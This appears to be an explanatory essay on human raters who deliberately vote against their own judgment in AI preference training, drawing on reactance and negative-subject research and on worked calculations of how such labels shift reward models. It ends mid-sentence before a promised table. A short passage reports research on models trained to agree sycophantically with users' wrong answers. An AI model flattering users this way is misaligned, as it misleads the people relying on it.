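# Reactance and contrarian motives among human raters in AI feedback

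## How human ratings train AI models, and what a contrary motive is

Companies that build AI language models train and test them partly on human judgment. A person reads two answers to the same question and says which is better. The company collects many thousands of these choices and uses them to train the model to give the kind of answer that people pick. This only works as intended if raters report what they think, and some may not. A rater who resents the employer, dislikes the technology or is tired of a widely accepted opinion can choose the worse answer on purpose, and that choice looks like any other in the data. How much such a rater matters depends on how the company uses the choices it collects.

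### From one comparison to a trained model

The method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts from a model that has already learned to predict text and to imitate good sample answers. Few people can write an ideal answer for the model to imitate when the issue is tone or safety, but most can say which of two answers they like better. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give this as the reason for collecting comparisons.

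The running example comes from PRISM, a research dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries gave feedback on answers from 21 language models. One rater asked whether the model knew who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and added that political positions can change and that it is good to check a current source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, and the record of that choice is called a preference label.

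In commercial work, raters follow a long document of instructions and may also have to rate how strong their preference is. According to Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early Anthropic project used an eight-point scale with no midpoint. Training kept only which answer the rater preferred, so a slight preference counted as much as a strong one. Lambert also notes that the preferred answer only has to be better than the other one and may still be wrong.

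The labels go into a reward model, typically a copy of a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score of an answer. Raters supply choices, not scores, so developers need a rule that connects the two. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A)\, -\, r(x,B))}}$$

On the left, *P* is the probability that a rater prefers answer *A* to answer *B* (the sign ≻ means "beats"), given the prompt *x*. On the right, *r*(*x*, *A*) and *r*(*x*, *B*) are the reward model's scores for the two answers, and *e* is a constant, about 2.718. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. With equal scores the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if *A* scores 1 point higher than *B*, 88% if it scores 2 points higher, and 95% if it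 scores 3 points higher. The formula therefore predicts that raters will sometimes pick the lower-scoring answer. In its basic form it also assumes that all raters share one scale of quality.

Training adjusts the scores so that the formula gives the raters' actual choices as high a probability as possible across the whole dataset. The South African label raises the score of GPT-4's answer relative to that of "Jacob Zuma". It also tends to raise the scores of other answers that resemble the winner. Because the winner was both correct and hedged, it takes many more labels to determine whether people liked the correctness or the hedging. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, interprets the score as representing whatever aspects of an answer the annotator judged it by. If spite influenced some annotators' choices, the score would reflect that too.

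In the last step, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point. No human rates most of these answers, so anything the reward model learned from the raters affects far more answers than they judged. Some developers skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly from the labels, a method called direct preference optimization. This method uses the same Bradley-Terry formula, so dishonest labels affect the language model too.

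### Who the raters are

Lambert writes that professional workforces now produce the datasets for the most popular models. Citing an internal document, Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, on the news site 404 Media, that OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. An earlier article, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), described hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, in a passage that ConductAtlas reproduces, mentions workers on outside data platforms who do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

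The work ranges from piecework to consultancy. In March 2025, Nieman Lab described a freelancer who scored chatbot replies against a rubric in half-hour blocks, mostly for $17 to $20 an hour. At the other end, lawyers, doctors and PhD holders grade answers in their own fields. Handshake, one of the firms that recruit them, had annualized AI-training revenue of nearly $1 billion, according to Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. In early December 2026, the platforms tracked in AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* advertised $24 to $300 an hour for law, medicine and finance.

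Ordinary users also rate model responses. OpenAI has shown some ChatGPT users two replies and asked which they prefer. Visitors to Arena, a public comparison site, vote for one of two models' answers or declare a tie. Many chatbots also have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* (May 2025) disclosed that an April update had used those clicks as an additional reward signal. These users have no supervisor and no contract to lose, so their opportunities for mischief differ from a contractor's.

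Human raters no longer do all of the judging. Developers also use language models to compare answers, and in mathematics and programming, software can often check whether an answer is correct. Liu and colleagues treat automatic checks as a complement to human ratings, because a program that verifies a sum cannot judge tone or helpfulness. They also note that many systems keep some human supervision to anchor the AI judges. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, regard preference data as still central to safety training, personalization and evaluation. Lambert writes that the exact balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, so outsiders cannot say how much of a current model's training a contrary rater could affect.

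### What a contrary rater opposes

A contrary motive is a wish to answer against a perceived target, regardless of one's own judgment of the answers. One psychological explanation is reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that feels threatened. In rating data, the target determines which answers lose votes.

A rater's contrary motive may be directed at the researcher or employer. The Project Lily documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, meaning less flattering to users. A contractor on such a project might compare two replies to a user's mediocre poem, one that gushes and one that points out the weak ending. The contractor might think the second is better but pick the first, because they are fed up with the company and its insistence on less flattery.

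A rater's contrary motive may also be directed at the model. One contractor who had worked for various AI companies told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst response to sabotage the models' training, and at other times chose at random. The contractor doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating. This is a single anonymous interview, and the article reports no check of the labels. It is enough to establish that a paid rater can have this motive, but not to estimate how many do.

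A rater can oppose a prevailing view without holding a grudge against anyone at work. Suppose a user asks whether a film that critics adore deserves its reputation. One answer explains why it does, and the other calls the film overrated. A rater who enjoyed the film and finds the first answer better argued still votes for the second because everybody always praises that film.

In practice, a rater can react against several of these targets at once. An irritated rater can see a cautious answer to a medical question as the company protecting itself, the chatbot preaching again, and official opinion.

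### Four sources of one label

PRISM also contains a neutral answer to the question "Is Kanye a good role model?" Suppose a company asks raters to choose between that answer and a blunt "no", and only one in ten picks the "no".

This rater may think that the neutral answer dodges the question. That is sincere dissent, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats such disagreement between reasonable annotators as a normal property of preference data. But the tenth rater may instead agree with the other nine but still vote for the blunt answer because the company wants a balanced one, which is a contrary motive. A tired rater with forty comparisons to go might have clicked the right-hand box without reading. Another might have read both answers carefully, had no opinion on Kanye West, and picked one because the form required a choice. Survey researchers call this last kind of response a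 non-attitude. All four cases add the same entry to the dataset, with the blunt answer as winner and the neutral answer as loser.

The last two sources are common enough that spite should not be the first explanation. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one PRISM participant had scored the neutral Kanye answer 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Another participant gave one exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, scores of 10, 50 and 100. They examined 44 cases in which a person had scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences formed on the spot, four as measurement failures such as careless reading, and one as a real but unsettled opinion.

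Their scheme has no category for contrary motives and would be poor at detecting them, because it tests whether people contradict themselves. A determined opponent who votes the same way every time would pass those tests and be classified as having genuine preferences.

Unsure or careless raters can evidently lean in one direction without opposing anyone, so a lopsided result doesn't prove opposition either. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful various prompts are, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. PRISM and PluriHarms are research datasets with numerical ratings, so these percentages are a poor guide to the rates in a company's pairwise labels. Telling the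 sources apart is, if anything, harder in company data, because companies seldom ask the same person the same thing twice.

Strategic rating is a borderline case. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that when developers pool everyone's labels into one score, raters whose preferences differ from those of other groups can have an incentive to report strategically. Someone who mildly prefers blunt answers might vote for every blunt answer, including the bad ones, to shift the average toward bluntness. Those votes misstate the rater's judgment of the answers, but the preference behind them is sincere.

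### Uniform inversion and targeted opposition

Contrary raters can also differ in how they vote, which probably affects the resulting model more than their reasons do. Uniform inversion means choosing the answer one thinks is worse in every comparison. Targeted opposition means voting against one kind of answer, such as the official or cautious one, and rating everything else normally.

A common extension of the Bradley-Terry model, which Liu and colleagues describe, makes the first pattern easy to express. It multiplies the score gap by a number β (beta) that belongs to the individual rater:

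$$P(A \succ B \mid x, \beta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(x,A)\, -\, r(x,B))}}$$

A β of 1 gives the original formula. Higher values describe a rater who picks the better answer more consistently, and a β of 0 describes one who chooses at random. When β is negative, the rater is more likely to pick the worse answer, and a large negative β describes uniform inversion. Cox's contractor, who by this account mixed random choices with deliberately bad ones, would have a negative β.

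No single β can describe targeted opposition, because the rater is reliable on most comparisons and contrary on a few. A better description leaves β alone and has the rater subtract a fixed penalty from every answer of the disliked kind before comparing. If both answers are of that kind, or neither is, the penalty cancels out and the rater votes like anybody else. Four invented comparisons show how far the two patterns diverge when the disliked kind is the cautious answer:

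| Comparison | Answer the rater thinks better | Vote under uniform inversion | Vote under targeted opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia: Canberra or Sydney | Canberra | Sydney | Canberra |
| Computer code that runs or code that crashes | Code that runs | Code that crashes | Code that runs |
| Drug dosage, with or without advice to ask a pharmacist | With advice | Without advice | Without advice |
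| Harmless joke about bosses, or a refusal to tell one | The joke | The refusal | The joke |

The two raters vote the same way on the dosage question. They differ on the joke, where the inverter votes *for* the cautious answer because he doesn't object to caution itself. Inverted votes oppose honest ones on every subject, whereas targeted votes all push in the same direction on one feature, and a reward model can learn that pattern as if it were a real preference.

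The first two rows also matter for detecting these raters. A company that mixes in questions with known answers, such as the one about Australia, will soon notice the inverter but not the targeted opponent, who gets them all right. Worse, someone who sincerely finds warnings and refusals tiresome could produce exactly the votes in the last column, and nobody could distinguish that person from the targeted opponent by the labels alone.

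## Psychological theories of why people push back

We can't identify a contrary motive from preference labels alone, so it helps to know what tends to produce one. Psychologists have studied this since the 1960s, mostly in students and readers of health campaigns. They have looked at people who resist being told what to do, want to spoil an experiment, or oppose a majority because it is the majority. None of the classic work involved rating AI answers, so we have to infer how it applies to raters.

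### Reactance

The American psychologist Jack Brehm published the theory of reactance in 1966. *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* (Reynolds-Tylus, 2019) divides it into four parts: a freedom, a threat to that freedom, reactance, and an attempt to restore the freedom. A change in American drinking law illustrates all four.

Before the drinking age was raised, college students of 19 or 20 could legally drink. Brehm defines a freedom as a belief, so drinking was a freedom only for students who knew they had the option and felt able to take it. People can also have freedoms to hold opinions and feelings. Someone who never thought a matter was theirs to decide can't feel reactance over it.

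Raising the drinking age from 18 to 21 took away the freedom to drink legally at 18, but much milder events can threaten a freedom. *Don't Tread on Me*, a handbook chapter on reactance theory (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026), includes attempts at persuasion and even a favor that the recipient feels pressed to return. Reactance is stronger when the threat is severe or the wish to persuade is obvious. Seeing someone put pressure on another person can also arouse it, though the bodily response comes later.

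People experiencing reactance can restore their freedom directly by doing the forbidden thing, which researchers call a boomerang effect. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a 1989 study in which underage students drank more after the drinking law changed. A student could also respond indirectly by watching friends drink, insulting the lawmakers or taking up smoking. If nothing works, people may give up and feel helpless.

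If an answer orders the user to see a doctor, a rater can defy the order and punish whoever gave it by voting for the other answer. But to feel reactance, the rater must first believe that the choice is free. A contractor who sees the company's guidelines as simply part of the job may not feel that they take away any freedom. Visitors to the public voting site Arena come to give their opinions, so they would probably resent any hint about how to vote.

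### How strong reactance is

Brehm believed nobody could measure reactance directly. For decades researchers inferred it from its supposed effects, and Reynolds-Tylus notes that they too often blamed reactance when a persuasive message failed.

Dillard and Shen measured reactance in two experiments in 2005, one with messages about flossing and one with messages urging students to drink less. Some participants read a forceful version and others a milder one. They all rated how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated the message made them, and wrote down what they had been thinking as they read. Coders then counted the negative thoughts.

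Dillard and Shen compared four accounts of reactance: anger alone, negative thoughts (arguing back) alone, the two acting separately, and the two so intertwined that their effects cannot be separated. The intertwined account fitted the data best, with anger and negative thoughts together explaining the whole effect of forceful wording on attitudes and intentions. A 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies, with 4,942 participants, also supported the intertwined account.

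Anger at a message doesn't prove reactance, because bad grammar or an ugly font can annoy readers too. So researchers also check whether readers felt a threat to their freedom. In *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, for example, participants rated how much they agreed with the statement "The message tried to pressure me."

Other scales measure how prone a person is to reactance in general. The best known, the Hong Psychological Reactance Scale, has 14 statements, including "I find contradicting others stimulating." The evidence is uneven on whether a company could use such a scale to identify people likely to push back. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a study in which a message presenting Covid vaccination as mandatory rather than voluntary aroused more reactance only in people with high trait scores. They also report that critics suspect the scales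 may only measure emotion.

The average effects are modest. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), a set of meta-analyses covering 33 studies, found a correlation of .20 between freedom-threatening language and reactance. This means that someone who reads a forceful message will be more reactant than someone who reads a mild one roughly 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording had no effect. Freedom-threatening language had a correlation of .21 with anger, and anger had a correlation of −.23 with persuasion. Multiplying the two gives an effect of forceful wording on persuasion, through anger, of only about −.05.

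*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 health studies with 10,658 participants and found that their results varied widely around the average. Some of this variation was associated with age, gender and type of sample. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026), a news report on that analysis, describes reactance's effect on persuasion as consistent but relatively weak. Adding more threatening features to a message did not reliably make the reaction stronger.

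A message can fail to persuade people without making them do the opposite. A student who ignores a lecture about flossing, for example, flosses as much as before. These correlations therefore don't show how many people reverse their behavior, as a contrary rater would.

Small irritations could still matter in close comparisons. Suppose a bossy tone lowers an answer's score by 0.2 points on the Bradley-Terry scale. Its chance of winning would fall from 50% to 45% if the two answers were otherwise tied, but only from 95% to 94% if it was otherwise 3 points ahead.

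### Participants who want to spoil the study

Martin Orne, who worked on hypnosis at Harvard Medical School, began by noting how obedient research participants are. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes giving people about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. In another version, participants had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next, and they still continued for hours. The groups had only three or four people each, so these results illustrate obedience more than they measure it.

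Orne's explanation was that people want to be a "good subject." They hope the study will succeed, so they work out what it is meant to show and act in ways that support that result. He called the cues they use "demand characteristics." These include campus rumors, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. For example, someone who takes the same test before and after a treatment can guess that the researcher expects a change.

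Orne also suspected that cues could backfire if they made the experimenter's expectations too plain, because participants may "lean over backwards to be honest" and bias the result in the opposite direction. This looks like defiance in the data, but the participants are trying to be honest. A conscientious rater who suspects that a company wants praise for its new model might rate the model lower in an effort to be fair.

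In 1966 the psychologist Joseph Masling gave a less friendly motive its lasting name, the "screw you effect." Flay (1972), in *A Scale to Measure Motivation and Behaviour in Psychological Experiments*, a student thesis that reviews this early literature, links it to students who resent compulsory participation and want revenge. It also summarizes a 1972 review by Weber and Cook, who distinguished four roles that a participant might play:

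| Role | What the participant does | A rater who thinks the company wants cautious answers |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Tries to confirm the hypothesis | Favors cautious answers |
| Faithful | Follows instructions and sets suspicions aside | Applies the guidelines as written |
| Negativistic | Tries to defeat the hypothesis or gives useless data | Votes against caution, or makes the labels worthless |
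| Apprehensive | Tries to make a good impression | Picks whatever a quality checker would respect |

Flay thought apprehension was a motive rather than a role, and that it could lead someone into any of the other roles. That seems right for paid raters, because worry about losing work could make them helpful, literal-minded or secretly resentful.

### Whether the negative subject exists

Plenty of evidence shows that participants resented research. In 1968 Chris Argyris reported on course evaluations by 600 undergraduates at a large university. Most brought up the requirement to take part in studies, often with hostility, and many described "beating the researcher" in ways the researcher never discovered. In an earlier survey at New York University, about 40% of students viewed compulsory participation unfavorably. Argyris compared the participant's position to that of a low-level employee,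 which makes this work more relevant to AI contractors than most laboratory psychology.

Actual sabotage was harder to establish. In conditioning experiments by Monte Page, a small proportion of participants knew which response the experimenter was rewarding but didn't give it. Page interpreted this as negativism. Weber and Cook objected that apprehension about being judged could nearly always explain such results equally well. In a conformity study, for instance, a participant who guesses the purpose may refuse to follow the group either to annoy the researcher or to avoid looking easily led.

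In the title of a 1977 paper, Larry Christensen asked whether the negative subject was a myth, a reality or an effect of prior experimental experience. A later paper, *Positive Self-Presentation*, instead presents the wish to look good as "a parsimonious explanation of subject motives."

If bad experiences in experiments lead people to sabotage later ones, people who have taken part in many experiments should behave worse than beginners. Early findings only partly support this prediction. A 1967 study that Flay describes found that students who had been in more than six experiments tried harder to cooperate than those who had been in one. In *Demand Characteristics and three conceptions of the frequently deceived subject*, Calder and co-authors (1970) first found that past experiments changed students' attitudes to research but not their performance. Their second study identified two kinds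 of experience that might bias results, but the participants with the most reason for suspicion performed without bias.

Flay's questionnaire gives some support for a negative role. He asked 140 students about 60 statements on research and how they behaved in it. In the statistical analysis, the good and negativistic roles formed a single factor, which suggests a range from helpful to hostile. But the students were only reporting their attitudes and habits, and nobody compared these reports with sabotage in an experiment.

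Many of these students evidently felt resentment, but it was a poor predictor of what they did. Contractors who complain about an AI company may likewise have a motive to push back, but most of them may still rate honestly. The students could believe they were helping science, though, while a contractor may feel no such loyalty to a company's product.

### From a guess to a contrary vote

A resentful participant can harm a study only if several conditions are met. Corneille and Lush group these conditions under awareness, motivation and strategy in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*.

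The participant first has to form a belief about what the study is for. Corneille and Lush allow for people who guess correctly, guess wrongly or don't guess at all. Klein, Doyen and colleagues (2012), in *Low Hopes, High Expectations*, point out that participants can pick up the experimenter's expectations through a computer too.

Next, the participant has to want to oppose the purpose he has guessed. If the real purpose is the opposite, his opposition helps the researcher. For example, a rater who thinks a company wants flattering answers would vote for frank ones out of spite, which helps the company if it is actually trying to reduce flattery.

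Finally, the rater needs a way to produce the contrary result. The simplest way is to fake it, by choosing the answer he thinks is worse. Corneille and Lush add that people can also produce real experiences that fit or defy an expectation, sometimes without realizing it. A rater who sets out to oppose cautious answers could come to find them worse. His votes would then be sincere, even though opposition had shaped his judgment.

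An invented example shows how these conditions combine. A company that favors caution has 1,000 raters. Five hundred guess its preference correctly, 100 wrongly think it wants bluntness, and 400 never wonder. If one in ten of the 600 who guess vote against what they think the company wants, that makes 50 votes against caution and 10 against bluntness, a net push of 40 against caution. But if two in ten also try to please the company, they add 100 votes for caution and 20 for bluntness, a net push of 80 toward caution. The company would see only the combined shift of 40 votes toward caution, not the contrary votes within it.

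### Going against the crowd

Raters can oppose other people as well as the company. In the 1960s the psychologist Richard Willis argued that there were two distinct ways of not conforming. An independent person gives the group's opinion no weight, while an anticonformist gives it negative weight. The anticonformist therefore depends on the group as much as a conformist does, and has to change position when the group does.

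Suppose a rater hears that 80% of users prefer a chatbot's long explanation of how to boil an egg to its short one. An independent rater who likes the short version better picks it regardless of what other users prefer. An anticonformist picks it because most users prefer the long one, and would have picked the long one if the figures had been reversed.

Paul Nail later developed this into a scheme that compares people's positions before and after they learn the group's view, and their public answers with their private opinions. An ordinary preference label records only one public answer, so without an earlier answer or evidence of the rater's private opinion, researchers can't tell independence from anticonformity.

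A related trait is the need for uniqueness, the wish to feel different from other people. It can lead someone to avoid a popular choice without any hostility toward those who made it. When there are many options, people with this trait can differ from the majority in different ways, such as collecting obscure jazz records or wearing unusual clothes. When they compare two answers, only one can be the unpopular choice, so they would all vote for the same one.

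### What this means for raters

The theories lead to different expectations about which answers would suffer, and about whether the votes of different raters would cancel out:

| Theory | What triggers opposition | Which answers lose votes | Would raters shift together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactance | Feeling pushed by an answer or an instruction | Answers that give orders, or those the instructions favor | Yes, if the same wording annoys many of them |
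| Negative-subject role | A guess about the company's aim, plus a grudge | Answers the company seems to want | Only if they guess alike |
| Anticonformity | A belief about what most people think | The supposed majority's choice | Only if they imagine the same majority |
| Need for uniqueness | Being like everyone else | The more popular-seeming answer | Yes, when there are two options and the popular one is obvious |

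Most of these patterns are forms of targeted opposition. Uniform inversion best fits a negativistic rater who wants to make the whole dataset useless.

Orne expected most participants to read clear cues the same way and to form many different guesses when the cues were vague. He added that a cue might be plain to psychology students and obscure to soldiers. Contractors on one project read the same guidelines, so they are more likely to guess alike than visitors to a public site who bring their own questions. That makes a shared bias possible, but only if many of them also want to oppose what they have guessed.

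Experiments on people who judge others resemble a rater's situation more than health campaigns do. In one study in *Reactance to Transgressors*, people in authority dealt with a student who had broken the rules of an essay contest. They treated him more harshly if he had said that he deserved the prize because it was his birthday. The data supported reactance, rather than a general bad mood, as the explanation. By analogy, guidelines that press raters to be generous to a certain kind of answer could make some of them stricter. The analogy is loose, since punishing a student is more personal than comparing two pieces of text.

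A label influenced by reactance can still be honest. For example, two replies to a user with a headache might give the same advice, except that one says the user *must* speak to a pharmacist before taking anything and the other says they *could*. A rater who chooses the second because the first sounds bossy is judging tone, which is part of what makes an answer good. His irritation may well be reactance, but his preference is real, and the company should want to know about it. He has a contrarian motive only if he would reject the first reply even while thinking it better, for example to annoy the company.

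Questionnaires can blur the difference between a negative reaction and a wish to oppose someone. The Salzburg State Reactance Scale includes "I felt irritated" and "I had a negative opinion about the source," but also "I wanted to oppose the person who tried to influence me." *Recognition and Resistance as Dual Pathways in Self-Relevant Advertising* adapted the scale to advertisements and averaged all ten statements into a single score. A rater who dislikes an answer's tone could therefore get the same score as one who wants to oppose whoever is trying to influence them.

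Reactance can also grow into a contrarian motive. After reading twenty replies full of orders, a rater may start voting against polite warnings too, including some he would have thought sensible that morning.

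## How contrary labels change what a model learns

Whether a few contrary raters matter on a large project depends mainly on how they vote and how evenly the honest raters divide. A short calculation shows their effect on a single pair of answers, and the Bradley-Terry formula then gives an idea of the effect on the model.

### Inverted votes and targeted votes

Suppose 1,000 raters compare two answers about the dosage of a painkiller. Answer A advises the user to check with a pharmacist and answer B doesn't. Honest raters choose A with probability *p*, and a share *q* of all raters is contrary. Assume the contrary raters hold the same range of opinions as everyone else and differ only in how they vote.

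Under uniform inversion, a contrary rater votes for A only when he thinks B is better, which happens with probability 1 − *p*. The observed rate of votes for A is therefore

$$(1-q)\,p + q\,(1-p) = p - q\,(2p-1)$$

Suppose honest raters choose A over B with probability *p* = 0.8, and a fraction *q* = 0.1 of 1,000 raters invert their preferences. The 900 honest raters cast 720 votes for A and the 100 inverters cast 20, so A wins 74% of the votes instead of 80%. The gap between the reward model's scores for A and B shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05. A stays ahead for any *q* below one half, because inverters shrink every vote margin by the same proportion. When *q* is exactly one half, every comparison looks like a tie, and above that the reward model learns the reverse of honest raters' preferences.

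Under targeted opposition to A, the contrary raters never vote for A, so its observed rate is simply (1 − *q*)*p*. B overtakes A once this falls below one half:

$$q > 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

| Honest support for A | A's votes with 10% inverters | A's votes with 10% opponents of A | Share of opponents that puts B ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 54% | 49.5% | about 9% |
| 60% | 58% | 54% | about 17% |
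| 80% | 74% | 72% | 37.5% |
| 95% | 86% | 85.5% | about 47% |

Inverters and opponents of A vote almost identically when nearly everyone prefers A, but they differ when the comparison is close. If an inverter slightly prefers A on average, he votes for it nearly as often as against it, so his votes mostly cancel out. An opponent of A still votes against it every time.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives a disagreement rate of 37% between raters for HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. If every comparison were equally close, raters would split roughly 75 to 25 on each one, and opponents would have to make up about a third of the raters to reverse the majority. Real datasets mix obvious cases with near ties, and a small group of opponents can reverse only the near ties.

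The same arithmetic applies to some other raters. Someone who clicks at random does half as much harm as an inverter. If 10% of raters clicked at random, A would fall from 80% to 77%. Raters who always reject one answer do the most harm when they all reject the same one, because opposing camps partly cancel out. If 10% of raters always reject A and another 10% always reject B, A gets 74%, the same as with 10% inverters.

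These figures overstate the effect of a rater with a milder dislike of A, who still picks it when it is clearly better. Also, *q* is a share of labels rather than of raters, so a contrary contractor who rates five times as much as his colleagues counts five times as much.

### From a small shift to a model's answers

Suppose that honest raters are evenly split over the pharmacist advice and that 6% of all raters refuse to vote for it. A's observed rate falls from 50% to 47%. The two scores would have been equal without the contrary raters, but a reward model that fits the new rate exactly scores A about 0.12 lower than B, since the natural logarithm of 0.47/0.53 is about −0.12.

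What this does to the language model depends on the penalty for drifting away from its starting point. Developers usually base the penalty on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL for short, which measures how differently two models spread their probability over possible answers. It is zero if they behave identically, and it grows when the new model often writes things that the old one would hardly ever have written. Without it, the model might discover odd text that the reward model happens to overrate and write little else. Training then looks for the model π that maximizes

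$$\text{average reward} - \lambda \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here π<sub>ref</sub> is the starting model and λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by *e*<sup>*r*/λ</sup>, where *r* is the answer's score, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The odds of A against B are therefore multiplied by *e*<sup>Δ*r*/λ</sup>, where Δ*r* is the change in the gap between their scores. With a λ of 0.1, a change of −0.12 gives an exponent of −1.2, which reduces A's odds to about 0.30 of their former value. If the model would have written A and B equally often, A would now make up only 23% of the cases where it writes one of the two.

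Slocum and colleagues say λ usually ranges from 0.01 to 0.1. At 0.01, the same shift would cut A's odds to about six millionths, which is a good reason not to take the formula literally.

The formula exaggerates honest majorities too. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, 80% of people prefer one answer, and the ideal model gives it 99.9999% of the time when λ is 0.1. A contrary minority has little effect on a majority that large. If 10% of raters are inverters, the model gives the other answer about once in 35,000 replies instead of once in a million, and no user would notice. But if honest support is only 55%, 10% targeted opponents reduce the favored answer from 88% of replies to 45%.

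*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the same ideal solution and states that it assumes unlimited preference data and training that finds the exact optimum. Real reward models learn from a finite number of comparisons, and real training has limited computing power. A reward model also can't fit each pair separately, so a three-point dip on one question about painkillers would probably disappear. The dip is more likely to last if it recurs wherever only one of the two answers has a warning.

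Shapira and colleagues show that the average reward for a feature depends on the average log-odds in comparisons between answers that have it and answers that lack it. A few strong preferences for the feature can therefore outweigh many weak ones against it. Raters who oppose warnings could win most of the close comparisons, and warnings could still have a higher average reward because of the cases where leaving one out would be plainly dangerous.

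Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the direction of a reward gap predicts a model's behavior. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of replies increased, the chosen reply was sycophantic more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others.

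That supports the direction of the effect, but not the size the formula gives for a gap as small as 0.12. The suspected bias was also a liking for agreeable answers, not opposition. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), an analysis of the training data behind widely used reward models, likewise suggests that standard training magnifies subtle quirks in the data.

### Why more labels don't remove a shared shift

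Companies collect many labels partly so that mistakes, such as random clicks and honest slips, cancel out. If raters are evenly divided over a kind of answer, chance typically moves the observed share of labels favoring it by about 5 percentage points in 100 independent labels, but by only half a point in 10,000.

Collecting more labels doesn't remove the three-point shift in the pharmacist example, because the shift is part of the average that the labels converge on. With 100 labels, the shift is smaller than the typical chance error. With 10,000, it is six times the typical chance error, so the reward model learns it reliably. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve annotators' bias toward conventional text, and that this bias persists as the preference data grow.

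Contrary raters can shift what a model learns without coordinating. If sixty raters mark down warnings, each for a different reason, the shift is the same as if they had planned it together.

Correlation among raters causes a separate problem. Contractors at one firm share managers, guidelines and pay, so their labels may resemble each other more than strangers' labels would. Statisticians express the cost with the Kish design effect:

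$$D = 1 + (n-1)\,\rho$$

In this formula, *n* is the size of each group and ρ (rho) measures how alike the labels within a group are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers' labels) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of raters by *D* gives the number of independent raters who would be equally informative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give an example with 1,000 raters in groups of 200, one label per rater, and a ρ of 0.1. *D* is then 20.9, so the 1,000 raters are as informative as about 48 independent ones.

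With 48 independent raters, the typical chance error is about 7 points instead of 1.6. The average shift stays at three points, but individual datasets vary much more around it. A project that hires one angry team could be far from the average, and an auditor would have trouble proving that anything was wrong.

Nobody has directly measured ρ among RLHF raters. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that correlation among votes on the same prompt made practically no difference in data from the public voting site Arena. But Arena visitors rarely judge the same prompt, and grouping votes by prompt can't detect the influence of a shared employer. AI judges can be far more correlated than the example assumes. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten repeated ratings by one model gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent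 ratings, so asking the same AI judge again does little to average out its errors.

### A model of distressed raters

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk developed their example for raters in distress. They suspect that people who work under sustained strain, for instance while reading about abuse or suicide, come to prefer answers that comfort the user at once, validate the user's feelings without conditions and put off practical advice. Their model of the effect is

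$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

where *p*<sub>0</sub> is the probability of choosing the comforting answer without distress, *f* is the share of labels that raters give while distressed, and δ (delta) is how much distress changes the probability. In one of their illustrations, distress affects 20% of labels and adds 15 percentage points, for a total shift of three points. An even split becomes 53 to 47, and the comforting answer gains about 0.12 in reward.

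This is the pharmacist example with the sign reversed. A rater who never votes for A has a δ of −*p*, which is −50 percentage points when honest raters are evenly split. A pool with 6% determined opponents therefore shifts the data as far as one with 20% mildly affected raters.

The illustrative values don't come from a dataset, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that distress has changed any preference labels. Most public reports of psychological strain are about content moderators. The strain could affect preference data if moderators also compare answers, or if the comparisons contain disturbing material.

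Their five predictions concern comforting answers, but some have plausible counterparts for contrary raters, which the right-hand column adds:

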